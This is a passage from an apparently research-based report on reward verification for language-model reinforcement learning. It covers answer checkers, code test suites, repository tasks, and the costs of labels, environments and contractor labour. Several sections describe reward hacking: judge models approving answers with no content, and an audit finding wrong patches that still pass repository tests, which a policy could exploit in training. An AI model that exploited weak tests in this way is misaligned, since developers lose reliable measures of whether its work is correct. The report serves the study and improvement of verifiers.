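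Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a model-based one produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. They also note exceptions, such as AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Huang and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a recall of only 0.72 to 0.78 on the mathematics sets, lower than Math-Verify's on each of them. They suggest that small models overthink simple comparisons.

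Some judge models approve answers with no mathematical content. Huang and colleagues tested several kinds of answer that contained no real solution, and one small mathematics model approved up to 78% of a given kind. Larger models generally approved fewer, but a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still approved 12% on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size. The xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first, approved about 1% or less of each main kind. The researchers think that written reasoning gives irrelevant text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

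### Checking rejected answers again

Rule-based checkers rarely accept wrong answers, so a common fix is to have a model recheck only the answers they reject. The model can restore reward for correct answers the checkers rejected, but any wrong answers they accepted still earn reward.

Models used as verifiers vary widely in accuracy and in how easily they are fooled. On Skywork-OR1, general-verifier found 84% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had missed, and 86% of the answers it restored were correct. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model found only 33% of the missed answers, and only 52% of the rewards it added were for correct answers. However, general-verifier was also among the models that most often approved answers without content. xVerify's 3-billion-parameter version found 71% of the missed answers, 91% of the answers it restored were correct, and it was much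 harder to fool.

In one of Huang and colleagues' training runs, adding a second check raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and made training take 25.7% longer. Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to recognise wrongly rejected answers. Using it made training take only 6% longer and raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four benchmarks from 51.8 to 54.5.

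Nearly all of that gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the researchers chose because the answers are hard to check. The score on it rose by 10 points, while the average on the other three benchmarks changed by about 0.2. The researchers graded those three with the original rule-based checker, which may have rejected some answer forms that the policy learned to use while training with TinyV. With a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores on those three benchmarks rose by 1.6 points on average.

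A cheaper option is to check only a random sample of rejections and estimate the false negative rate, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If the rules accept A answers and a second model approves k of the rejected answers in a sample containing a share q of all rejections, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{FNR}}=\frac{k/q}{k/q+A}$$

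Suppose the rules accept 600 answers and reject 400. The second model checks 40 of the rejected answers (10%) and approves 6. This implies that the rules wrongly rejected about 60 answers, a false negative rate of 60/660, or about 9%. The estimate assumes that the rules accept only correct answers and that the second model is right. A developer can use it to adjust the training update, but it does not show which of the unchecked answers deserve a reward.

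### Wrong keys and wrong checks

A second check compares the answer with the same key, so it cannot repair a wrong key. If the correct answer is 12 but the key lists 21, even a perfect equivalence test rejects 12 and accepts 21. The error rates reported by Huang and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues generally do not include such cases, because their language models judged whether an answer matched the key. Xu and colleagues did find three questions with wrong keys during their review.

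Finding a wrong key requires evidence from outside the dataset. *RIMO* uses the official answer if there is one. Otherwise, it normally keeps a problem only if at least two of three community sources give the same answer. Dropping questions where a strong model never matches the key would also remove many wrong keys, because the model will rarely give the same wrong answer. However, it would remove some of the hardest valid questions too.

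When a key is incomplete, as in the example of the two primes, a developer can instead reword the question so that only one answer is correct, add the missing answers to the key, or replace the key with a program that tests whether an answer has the required property. For the primes, the program would check that both numbers are prime and differ by 2.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses programs to check the policy's counterexamples to mathematical statements. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate program for each statement. Of the 3,506 records for reinforcement learning, 2,318 have no confirmed reference answer, so a conventional checker could not have used them.

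One of the researchers reviewed 177 verdicts and agreed with 99 of the 101 acceptances and 74 of the 76 rejections. None of the four errors came from a faulty checking program. The approach avoids listing every correct answer, but it works only if a program can test the property, and a developer has to check each program.

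## Programs checked by tests

Programming tasks use a test suite instead of an answer key, and a program normally has to pass every test to earn the reward. The tests check only the program's behaviour, so it can use any method or style. The accuracy of the grading depends mainly on which inputs the suite contains.

Most training problems come from contest sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder. These sites publish problem statements and contestants' programs but keep most of their tests private. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that more than 100,000 problems have public statements and correct solutions. Developers have to write their own tests to use these problems for reinforcement learning.

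### Building a contest task

A contest statement describes the input, the required output, and the limits on input size and running time. For example, the input might be n jobs and a list of pairs in which one job must come before the other, and the required output might be an order that satisfies every pair. Turning such a statement into a training task requires a generator, a validator, a reference solution and sometimes a special checker.

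The generator is a program that writes test inputs. In the system Wang and colleagues built at ByteDance, a language model reads the problem statement, lists the constraints and the mistakes contestants are likely to make, and then writes a generator and about 20 commands for running it. One command might produce ten jobs with a few random pairs, and another might produce 100,000 jobs in a single chain, which is too long for a language model to write out itself. Running the same commands with new random seeds produces more tests.

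The validator checks that each input meets the constraints in the problem statement. For example, an input that requires job A to precede job B and job B to precede job A has no valid order, so it is meaningless as a test. When the validator rejects an input, the model that wrote the generator is told why and revises its program. A model also writes the validator, so the system tries it on the sample inputs in the statement. This catches a validator that rejects valid inputs, but not one that overlooks a constraint. People make such mistakes too, and one problem at the 2007 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest had an incorrect test.

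The reference solution, usually a program that the contest site accepted, runs on each valid input and supplies the expected output. If the reference solution has a bug, other programs must match any wrong outputs it produces to pass the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in the coding benchmark HumanEval are wrong.

For many problems, the grader can compare the program's output with the expected output. The job problem, like the earlier question about two primes, can have several right answers, so it needs a special checker. If there are three jobs and job 1 must come first, both 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 are correct. With no pairs, n jobs have n! valid orders, which is too many to store when n is large. The checker instead confirms that every job appears once and that every pair is in the right order. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25.4%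 of the problems in its HardTests dataset needed a special checker.

Tests also have to catch programs that are correct but too slow. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately. On a tree with 100,000 nodes and an average depth of 12, it performs about 1.2 million additions and finishes quickly. On a single chain of the same size, it performs about 5 billion. The program would pass a suite made only of random trees, which are usually shallow.

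### The early collections

MBPP, a set of short Python problems from 2021, has handwritten tests. APPS, from the same year, has 10,000 problems with tests collected from the web. Both approaches are hard to scale because writing tests by hand takes a lot of work and most contest tests are private. CodeContests, published in 2022, added tests by altering existing inputs. TACO, from 2023, used a language model to write the inputs directly.

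Altering a valid input can make it break the problem's constraints. Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, and only 67.1% passed. Inputs that a model writes directly can also break constraints, and they tend to be small, so they rarely expose slow programs.

He et al. report that 60% of the programs that passed the APPS tests were wrong. Of the programs that passed the CodeContests tests, 46% had the right logic but were too slow for the human-written tests.

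Adding tests catches more incorrect programs, but the added tests can also be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured success rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the model-written programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of these programs turned out to be wrong.

| Corpus | Year | Problems | Source of the tests |
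|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 2021 | 974 | People |
| APPS | 2021 | 10,000 | Tests collected from the web |
| CodeContests | 2022 | 13,610 | Altered copies of existing inputs |
| TACO | 2023 | 26,433 | Inputs written by a language model |
| CodeContests+ | 2025 | 11,690 | Model-written generators and validators |
| HardTests | 2025 | 26,600 | Model-written inputs and generators, including some aimed at flawed solutions |
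| CodeContests-O | 2026 | 11,682 | Generators revised after trials on known solutions |
| RobustTests | 2026 | about 3,300 in the training subset | Inputs aimed at nearly correct programs |

These collections overlap heavily. CodeContests+, CodeContests-O and RobustTests derive from CodeContests, and HardTests draws on CodeContests and TACO. Some collections, such as Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2, combine programming problems with other tasks that a program can check.

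### Four attempts at better tests

CodeContests+ leaves out unusable problems, such as those that depend on a missing image. It replaces every test for the remaining problems and adds checkers for those with several valid outputs. Its smallest version averages 25 tests per problem, and its largest averages 98.

HardTests focuses more on inputs that break plausible but flawed programs. GPT-4o describes some flawed solutions to a problem, proposes cases where they would fail or run too slowly, and writes an input generator for each case. For yes-or-no problems, it writes a separate generator for each answer, because nearly all random inputs might lead to "no". To guard against faulty reference solutions, HardTests runs up to eight human-written programs and looks for two that agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

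*CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback from real programs. The system runs the tests on solutions already known to be correct or incorrect and shows GPT-5 which ones the tests misclassified. GPT-5 then revises the generator and its commands. The process stops when the tests accept at least 95% of the correct solutions and reject at least 90% of the incorrect ones, or after three rounds of revision.

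*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost-correct programs to create new tests. A model writes faulty solutions, and the system keeps those that pass some but not all of the existing tests. It then requests new tests that the reference solution passes and at least one of these programs fails. Finally, it groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch and draws from every group, so that most of the tests in a suite of 40 do not target the same bug.

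The validators rejected about 30% of the tests generated for RobustTests, but a manual inspection found that about 10% of the accepted tests were also invalid. If the invalid tests were spread randomly, a suite of 40 would contain about four on average, and only 1.5% of problems would have none. They are probably concentrated in certain problems, but a single invalid test can leave every correct program without a reward.

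Zhang and colleagues therefore give partial credit. The reward is 1.1 if a program passes every test, −0.1 if it passes none, and otherwise 0.1 times the fraction of tests it passes. A correct program that fails one faulty test out of 40 gets 0.0975, which is small but more than most wrong programs get.

Under GRPO, a small difference in partial credit can produce a full-sized update, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that partial credit is 0.1 times the fraction of tests passed, and that four of 8 rollouts pass half the tests while the other four pass 90%. The rewards are 0.05 and 0.09, with a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so the advantages are −1 and +1. The update can lead the policy towards a correct solution in steps, or it can reinforce a wrong approach that happens to handle most inputs.

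### How accurate the suites are

The true positive rate (TPR) of a test suite is the share of correct programs that it accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs that it rejects. The false negative rate is 1 − TPR, and the false positive rate is 1 − TNR. Invalid tests and missing checkers mainly lower the TPR, while gaps in coverage lower the TNR.

Averages can hide problems that are useless for training. Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million programs written by contestants on 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of them, the original CodeContests tests accepted at most 10% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. These tests have a high true negative rate (TNR) because they reject almost every program, including correct ones.

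Because a program has to pass every test, adding tests to a suite can raise its true negative rate (TNR, the share of incorrect programs it rejects) but never its true positive rate (TPR, the share of correct programs it accepts). If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of rejecting a correct program, a suite of 25 tests would accept 97.5% of correct programs and a suite of 100 would accept 90.5%. Cai and colleagues found a milder trade-off in CodeContests+, where the TNR rose from 86.0% to 89.4% and the TPR fell from 85.7% to 83.8% between the smallest version and the largest.

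The table combines their measurements with those from *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which extended CodeContests+ with tests aimed at specific wrong programs to create CodeContests++. All figures are percentages.

| Test suite | Cai and colleagues: TPR | TNR | Shi and colleagues, ordinary problems: TPR | TNR | Special-checker problems: TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 85.2 | 81.5 | 99.0 | 76.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
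| TACO | – | – | 96.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| HardTests | 68.1 | 89.2 | 98.3 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 75.4 |
| CodeContests+ | 83.8 | 89.4 | 96.0 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 84.0 |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4 | 90.9 | – | – | – | – |
| CodeContests++ | – | – | 95.9 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 96.1 |

The two papers report very different figures for the same datasets, so figures from one should not be compared with figures from the other. Cai and colleagues used about 11 million programs. Shi and colleagues used C++ programs for 2,000 problems, removed invalid tests before measuring anything, and applied their own checkers to the problems with several valid outputs. Their validator rejected 29% of the tests in CodeContests, and removing these probably explains much of the dataset's 99.0% TPR on ordinary problems. Differences in compilers and computers may also contribute to the disagreement, since a correct program close to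 the time limit can fail on a slower machine.

Invalid tests can make a suite look better at catching wrong programs. When Shi and colleagues removed them from CodeContests+, the true negative rate (TNR) on special-checker problems fell from 82.2% to 82.1%, because a few wrong programs had failed only on invalid inputs.

The best scores in the table are probably too high. CodeContests-O tuned its test generators on known solutions from the same pool it later used to measure their accuracy. Before this tuning, the suite already had a TPR of 86.0% and a TNR of 89.4%, so most of its TNR advantage over the original CodeContests did not depend on the tuning. The additional tests in CodeContests++ target wrong programs that the CodeContests+ tests had accepted, and may catch a smaller share of the mistakes in new programs.

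How often a passing program is correct also depends on who wrote it. He and colleagues found that 81.5% of human contestants' programs that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 79.1% for HardTests. For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, the figures were 61.0% and 79.2%. The likely reason is that 30.0% of the wrong programs by the models they tested were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those by people, and HardTests includes more of the large inputs that expose slow programs. In reinforcement learning a model writes all the programs, so ranking the test suites by their results on contestants' programs may give the wrong order.

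### When most programs are wrong

As with any verifier, the share of a suite's rewards that go to wrong programs depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a share p of the rollouts is correct, the share of rewards that go to correct programs is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

If 5% of rollouts are correct, and the tests pass 95% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones, half of all rewards go to wrong programs. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong, and on average 47.5 programs from each group pass the tests and are rewarded.

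The measurements by He and colleagues show this effect with real programs. The table gives the percentage of accepted programs that were correct.

| Test suite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, easiest problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest problems | GPT-4o, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6 | 10.8 | 57.7 |
| TACO | 96.4 | 17.8 | 63.3 |
| HardTests | 95.2 | 55.9 | 82.4 |

The choice of test suite hardly matters on easy problems, but on hard ones about nine in ten of the small model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong. The small model seldom solved the hardest problems, so the figures for those may rest on few correct programs, but all three suites tested the same programs.

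False positives also affect which groups of rollouts contribute to training. If the policy cannot solve a problem, its group should contribute nothing. But if each wrong program has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one rollout passes in 34% of groups of 8 and 56% of groups of 16. *DAPO*'s filter would keep these groups with a false pass. In practice, the errors are not independent and are concentrated in the problems with the weakest tests.

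In the 5% example, a correct program is still 19 times as likely to earn the reward as a wrong one. The average update therefore favours correct programs, so the false positives do not necessarily waste half of the learning. They are more dangerous when the model can exploit them.

### What better tests gained in training

Several teams trained the same model with different test suites and compared the results on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems.

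| Comparison | Model | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medium problems only | Qwen2.5-32B | CodeContests: 78.6% | CodeContests+: 81.2% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | TACO: 37.0% | HardTests: 39.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | CodeContests: 27.1% | CodeContests-O: 34.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | CodeContests+: 65.4% | RobustTests: 68.4% |

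The rows use different selections of problems, so only the gaps within a row are meaningful. Most are 2 to 3 percentage points. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the gains were smaller on easy problems (0.7 points) and hard ones (1.1 points).

Training with weak tests can make a model worse. Qwen3-4B solved 38.5% of the problems before reinforcement learning, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with those from HardTests. These differences are small because the evaluation had only 105 problems. The gap was clearer when He and colleagues gave each model ten attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any succeeded. The model trained with HardTests solved 68 problems (64.8%), and the one trained with TACO solved 60 (57.1%).

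Training with CodeContests-O produced the largest gain, 7.5 points, but it started from a supervised fine-tuned model that scored 25.1%, below the 29.3% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. After reinforcement learning, only the models trained with CodeContests-O and with the largest version of CodeContests+ scored higher than Qwen's.

These experiments also suggest that test suites need to accept correct programs as well as reject wrong ones. Cai and colleagues measured a high TNR (89.2%) but a low TPR (68.1%) for HardTests, and the model trained on it scored only 26.5%. The largest CodeContests+ suite had almost the same TNR but a higher TPR (83.8%), and the model trained on it scored 29.6%. Across the six suites they used for training, the sum of TPR and TNR predicts the model's score better than TNR alone. But six results are a small sample, and other measurements conflict with the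 low TPR for HardTests.

In the RobustTests experiment, the top-scoring model received partial credit, while the others received all-or-nothing rewards. With all-or-nothing rewards, the model trained on RobustTests still scored 67.8%, so the tests account for most of its lead over CodeContests+. Leaving out the validators lowered the score to 66.0%, and adding partial credit then raised it to 67.2%, so partial credit seems to help most when the tests are bad.

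Each of the four papers ranks its own suite first, and the order of the others is less certain. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between HardTests, CodeContests+ and tests that a model wrote directly, with all three scoring between 65.3% and 65.8%. However, they limited every suite to about 40 tests per problem and rebuilt HardTests themselves, which may have removed some of HardTests' advantage. Independent comparisons on the same problems would measure each method's contribution more reliably.

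### Repository tasks

Contest programs are short and written from scratch, while most professional programming involves changing existing code. In a repository task, the policy has to fix a bug or add a feature in a software project. Dataset builders often find these tasks in a project's history by looking for changes in which a developer fixed a reported problem and added tests for it.

Suppose a statistics library contains the faulty median function from earlier, and a user reports that it gives the wrong result for lists of even length. The task's environment contains the library at the commit (saved version) just before the developer's fix. The prompt is the user's report, usually called an issue. The policy can read files, run commands and edit the code, and its final set of edits is called its patch.

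The grader then runs two groups of tests. As Barber and Denain explain, SWE-bench Verified labels them FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. In the example, one checks that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. PASS_TO_PASS tests already pass and should still pass after the fix, such as a check that the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2, or that the library's other functions still work. Without these tests, a patch could fix the median, break something else and still earn the reward.

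A builder sorts tests into the two groups by running them before and after applying the developer's own patch, which serves as the reference solution. A test that fails both times can't be used as a check. This procedure confirms that at least one patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches may still fail. For example, if the developer's tests check for an exact error message that isn't in the issue, a patch with different wording will fail.

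SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym are open collections of such tasks for training. SWE-Gym takes its tasks from real issues, while R2E-Gym starts from commits and uses models to write missing tests and problem descriptions. SWE-smith relies less on a repository's history and inserts new bugs into working code. Terminal tasks apply the same idea outside code repositories. The policy works at a command line, and tests check the files or running programs it leaves behind.

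Barber and Denain report that commercial coding environments are also moving beyond a repository with two groups of tests. One founder described environments that include GitHub, the project-management program Linear and a code editor, as in a software engineer's workplace. These environments are more realistic, but someone still has to decide which results to reward.

### Wrong patches that pass

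Repository tests have the same gaps in coverage as contest tests, but there is usually no large archive of correct and incorrect solutions for measuring those gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan used an automated system to search for patches known to be wrong that the tests would accept. Gupta and Joshi report that the search succeeded on 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks and at least 25.0% of the R2E-Gym tasks. With a single attempt per task, it succeeded on 18.4% of the SWE-bench Verified sample.

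These are shares of tasks. A task counts as faulty if the search found a single wrong patch that passes the tests, even if a policy would be unlikely to write it. The shares therefore do not mean that the tests accept a quarter of all wrong patches, and they are not comparable with the false positive rates of the contest suites.

However, training also involves many attempts. If a task's tests accept 1 in 100 of a policy's wrong patches, and the policy makes 64 independent failed attempts, there is a 47% chance that at least one earns the reward. If one does, the next update makes that patch more likely. Gupta and Joshi found audits of such tasks but no study of how the tasks' errors affect a policy in training, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

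In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the additional tests that a model wrote to repair tasks were defective and rejected the reference patch. Adding such a test would make the task worse, because the correct patch could no longer earn the reward, even though a wrong patch would also be rejected. A better procedure, which checked its repairs by running them in the task's own software container, fixed 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks. Running a new test on the reference patch catches the most obvious defects, but the test may still reject a correct patch that works differently.

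### Passing tests and good engineering

Tests would measure only part of what makes code good even if they accepted every correct program and rejected every wrong one. A patch for the median function might return the right number but sort the user's list in place, leaving the data in a different order. A test could catch this if someone thought to write one. Other faults are harder to test for, such as a patch that copies the same 50 lines into three files, or one that makes the next change to the library much more difficult.

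A researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain said that many solutions may pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering trade-offs. With a reward of 0 or 1, all passing patches get the same reward, so GRPO cannot train the model to write a clear patch rather than a barely readable one.

Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not solve this. As He and colleagues note, high code coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the program's lines, makes finding faults more likely but does not guarantee it. A test can run a line without checking its result, and coverage does not measure whether another programmer could understand the line.

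To reward these qualities, a developer needs a second source of judgement, such as a readability rubric or an experienced programmer who compares passing patches. That brings back the errors of judge models and human annotators, but the developer can limit their effect by judging style only in patches that pass the tests.

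## What labels and tasks cost

A developer pays once to create a label or task, then pays again each time a grader scores a new rollout. If an item costs C to create and the developer uses it to score N rollouts at a cost of g each, every scored rollout costs

$$\frac{C}{N}+g$$

A test suite is expensive to build, but grading a rollout with it takes only the computer time needed to run the tests. An AI judge can cost almost nothing to set up, but each new rollout needs another call to the judge. Human comparisons each cover two fixed responses, so they can't be used to score new rollouts until a reward model is trained on them.

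### Human and AI labels

According to Lambert, a human preference item costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs under $0.01. The gap was narrower in 2023, when Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI one on Reddit summaries. They based the human estimate on Google Cloud's annotation service, which charged about $0.11 per 50 words, and an average item length of 304 words. They based the AI estimate on GPT-4's prices, although they used PaLM 2 for the labelling in their experiments. Each AI label required two runs, one for each order of the summaries. A run used 830 input tokens at $0.03 per thousand and 61 output tokens at $0.06 per thousand, so two runs would cost $0.057. The estimates exclude the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

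Paying several annotators per pair widens the price gap between human and model labels. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a price of ¥6.3 for three annotators to label one pair. Nine responses to a prompt make 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at that rate, though the paper's total is about ¥150. GPT-3.5 labelled the nine responses for ¥0.32. Having it first check mathematics and multiple-choice answers against a key raised the cost to ¥0.35, and the share of its labels that human checkers accepted rose from 58.6% to 68.4%.

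Lambert describes a smaller contract for human comparisons, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. At $5 each, that would buy about 100,000 comparisons. Teams expect to discard more of the early batches, while they are still adjusting the instructions. If two of the six batches are unusable, each remaining comparison costs $7.50.

The responses that annotators compare should come from a recent version of the model in training, so a team can't collect comparisons years ahead. Delaying collection is also difficult because vendors schedule mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a final model.

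### Tasks and environments

The people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000.

The environment can add to the cost of each task. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and one interviewee had seen figures of around $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack. If each replica supports 200 tasks, the simple one adds $100 per task and the complex one adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which would cost at least several million dollars at $20,000 each. The buyer can reuse a replica for later models without paying again.

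Automation probably makes some coding tasks much cheaper. The pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a benchmark of Python tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate, and the pipeline discarded every candidate whose tests did not confirm the fix. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, which would have cost about $25 million at $1,000 each.

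Mathematics questions are also relatively cheap to produce, since most need an answer key but no environment.

### A sample budget

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 human comparisons, 100,000 AI labels and 5,000 program tasks at these prices.

| Purchase | Price each | Total | How it scores a new rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human comparisons | $1 to over $10 | $100,000 to over $1 million | Through a reward model |
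| 100,000 AI labels | Under $0.01 | Under $1,000 | Through a reward model, or by calling the judge again |
| 5,000 program tasks | $200 to $2,000 | $1 million to $10 million | By running the tests |

The program tasks cost the most, but their tests can score every program the policy writes. If the developer uses each task in five training runs, with 64 rollouts per task in each run, the tests score 1.6 million rollouts, and the purchase price is between $0.63 and $6.25 per rollout. Part of that price pays for the problem and its environment, which the other two purchases don't include.

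Asking people to judge the same 1.6 million rollouts at $1 to $10 each would cost $1.6 million to $16 million, and training would have to wait for their answers. A reward model trained on the 100,000 comparisons can judge the rollouts for $0.06 to $0.63 each in labeling costs, plus a little compute. But the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like the ones people compared, so the developer may have to buy new comparisons before reaching 1.6 million rollouts.

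An AI judge that scores each rollout directly would cost less than $16,000 at $0.01 a call. Grading ten rubric criteria one at a time would raise that to as much as $160,000. Both figures are for short responses, and a judge that has to read hundreds of pages of code and command output costs far more. None of these totals includes the cost of errors, which can make a cheap label expensive to use.

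### Compute spent on each task

A cheap task can be a poor bargain if the policy's attempts at it cost much more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, make this argument for Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks. In August 2025, they put the average transcript on an advanced task at around 100,000 tokens and projected half a million within a year. They priced these tokens at $15 per million, which xAI charged for output from its Grok 4 model, and assumed 64 rollouts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1:

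$$64\times 500{,}000\times\frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000}=\$480$$

Five uses in research and production runs bring the total to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues concluded that saving money with a $100 task makes little sense, and predicted that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Most of the prices that Barber and Denain later heard were $2,000 or less.

The token price is probably too high an estimate of a laboratory's cost. Customers pay that price, so the laboratory loses that much only if it could have sold the same compute. If the compute itself costs a third as much, the total falls to $800. A transcript also includes files and command output that the policy reads but does not write, and providers usually charge less for those tokens.

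Erdil and colleagues also projected longer transcripts without projecting lower prices. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that rate applied here, it would cancel out the fivefold growth in length, and five uses would cost no more than they did in 2025, about $480. But laboratories mainly train their newest models, whose prices may not fall as quickly.

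*DAPO* uses groups of 16 rollouts, which would cut the cost by three quarters, but a long run may return to the same task several times, which would raise it. The calculation also leaves out the parameter updates. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* cites a study in which rollouts took more than 70% of reinforcement learning time. If cost is proportional to time, the other steps would add at most about 40% to the cost of the rollouts.

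The figure of five uses is also an assumption. One person told Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time, and a stronger model may start above that level.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much wider range of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's calculation uses 320 rollouts at $7.50 each, so the two estimates differ mainly in cost per rollout. One reader of the post thought its range was 10 to 100 times too low.

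Even if the $2,400 is right, it does not follow that a task should cost about as much as its compute. What matters is how many more useful tasks the extra money buys. If a task costs p, its compute costs c, and a share w of tasks teach the policy nothing, each useful task costs

$$\frac{p+c}{1-w}$$

Suppose half of all $100 tasks are useless, compared with a tenth of $1,000 tasks. If each task also uses $2,400 of compute, the total cost per useful task is $5,000 for the $100 tasks and about $3,800 for the $1,000 tasks. With $200 of compute per task, those totals fall to $600 and about $1,300. The $1,000 tasks are the better buy only if compute costs more than about $1,000 per task.

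A developer can also avoid some of the waste by running the policy on each task before training. Eight rollouts at $7.50 each cost $60 per task and would expose many tasks that the policy always or never solves. They are less likely to expose a test suite that rewards wrong answers, and training on a task with such a suite can make the policy worse.

### The market for environments

Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Compute costs far more. They also cite a projection that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026.

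Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell environments, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Investors are still funding new ones, including one in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Older data companies are also moving toward reinforcement learning. A Scale AI manager said that more than half of the company's training work involved it, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

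A vendor can sell the same environment to several laboratories. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs roughly four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. If the budget above uses non-exclusive prices, exclusive rights to the 5,000 program tasks would cost between $4 million and $50 million. The premium is about what a vendor would lose by turning away three or four other customers, since each additional sale costs it almost nothing.

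According to ChinaTalk, vendors want to sell quickly because an environment loses value as models improve. In *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, Scale AI advertises ready-made environments delivered in weeks rather than quarters. ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories. Some of these laboratories reportedly buy the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves them the cost of finding out which environments work.

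### What contractors earn

Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit contractors to write tasks, rubrics and reference answers and to grade responses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* lists advertised pay of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job listing for people with a few years' experience or postgraduate study, offers $50 to $60.

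Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports average pay of $111 an hour at Mercor and $31 for AI trainers in general, both from Mercor's own figures. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms' offers open to US residents in late 2026. For the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one.

These rates help explain the price of a comparison. An annotator who is paid $50 an hour and spends five minutes on a pair earns about $4 for it. If three annotators judge each pair, as in Nvidia's corpora, their pay alone comes to $12.50 per pair.

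An hourly rate is a poor guide to income because contractors don't always have work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 a day each, or little more than an hour's pay at the company's average rate.

The Turkish news site Bianet interviewed a contractor whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she went over it. The project's workforce tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to 3 hours over her last two weeks. She was not paid for time spent waiting for tasks. Another contractor learned by email that his two-year project had ended.

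Such accounts can't show how common these conditions are, but some of the complaints have led to lawsuits. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that, among other things, it hadn't paid workers for waiting time and had misclassified them as contractors. Surge AI faces similar claims about pay and classification.

### Quality control and supply

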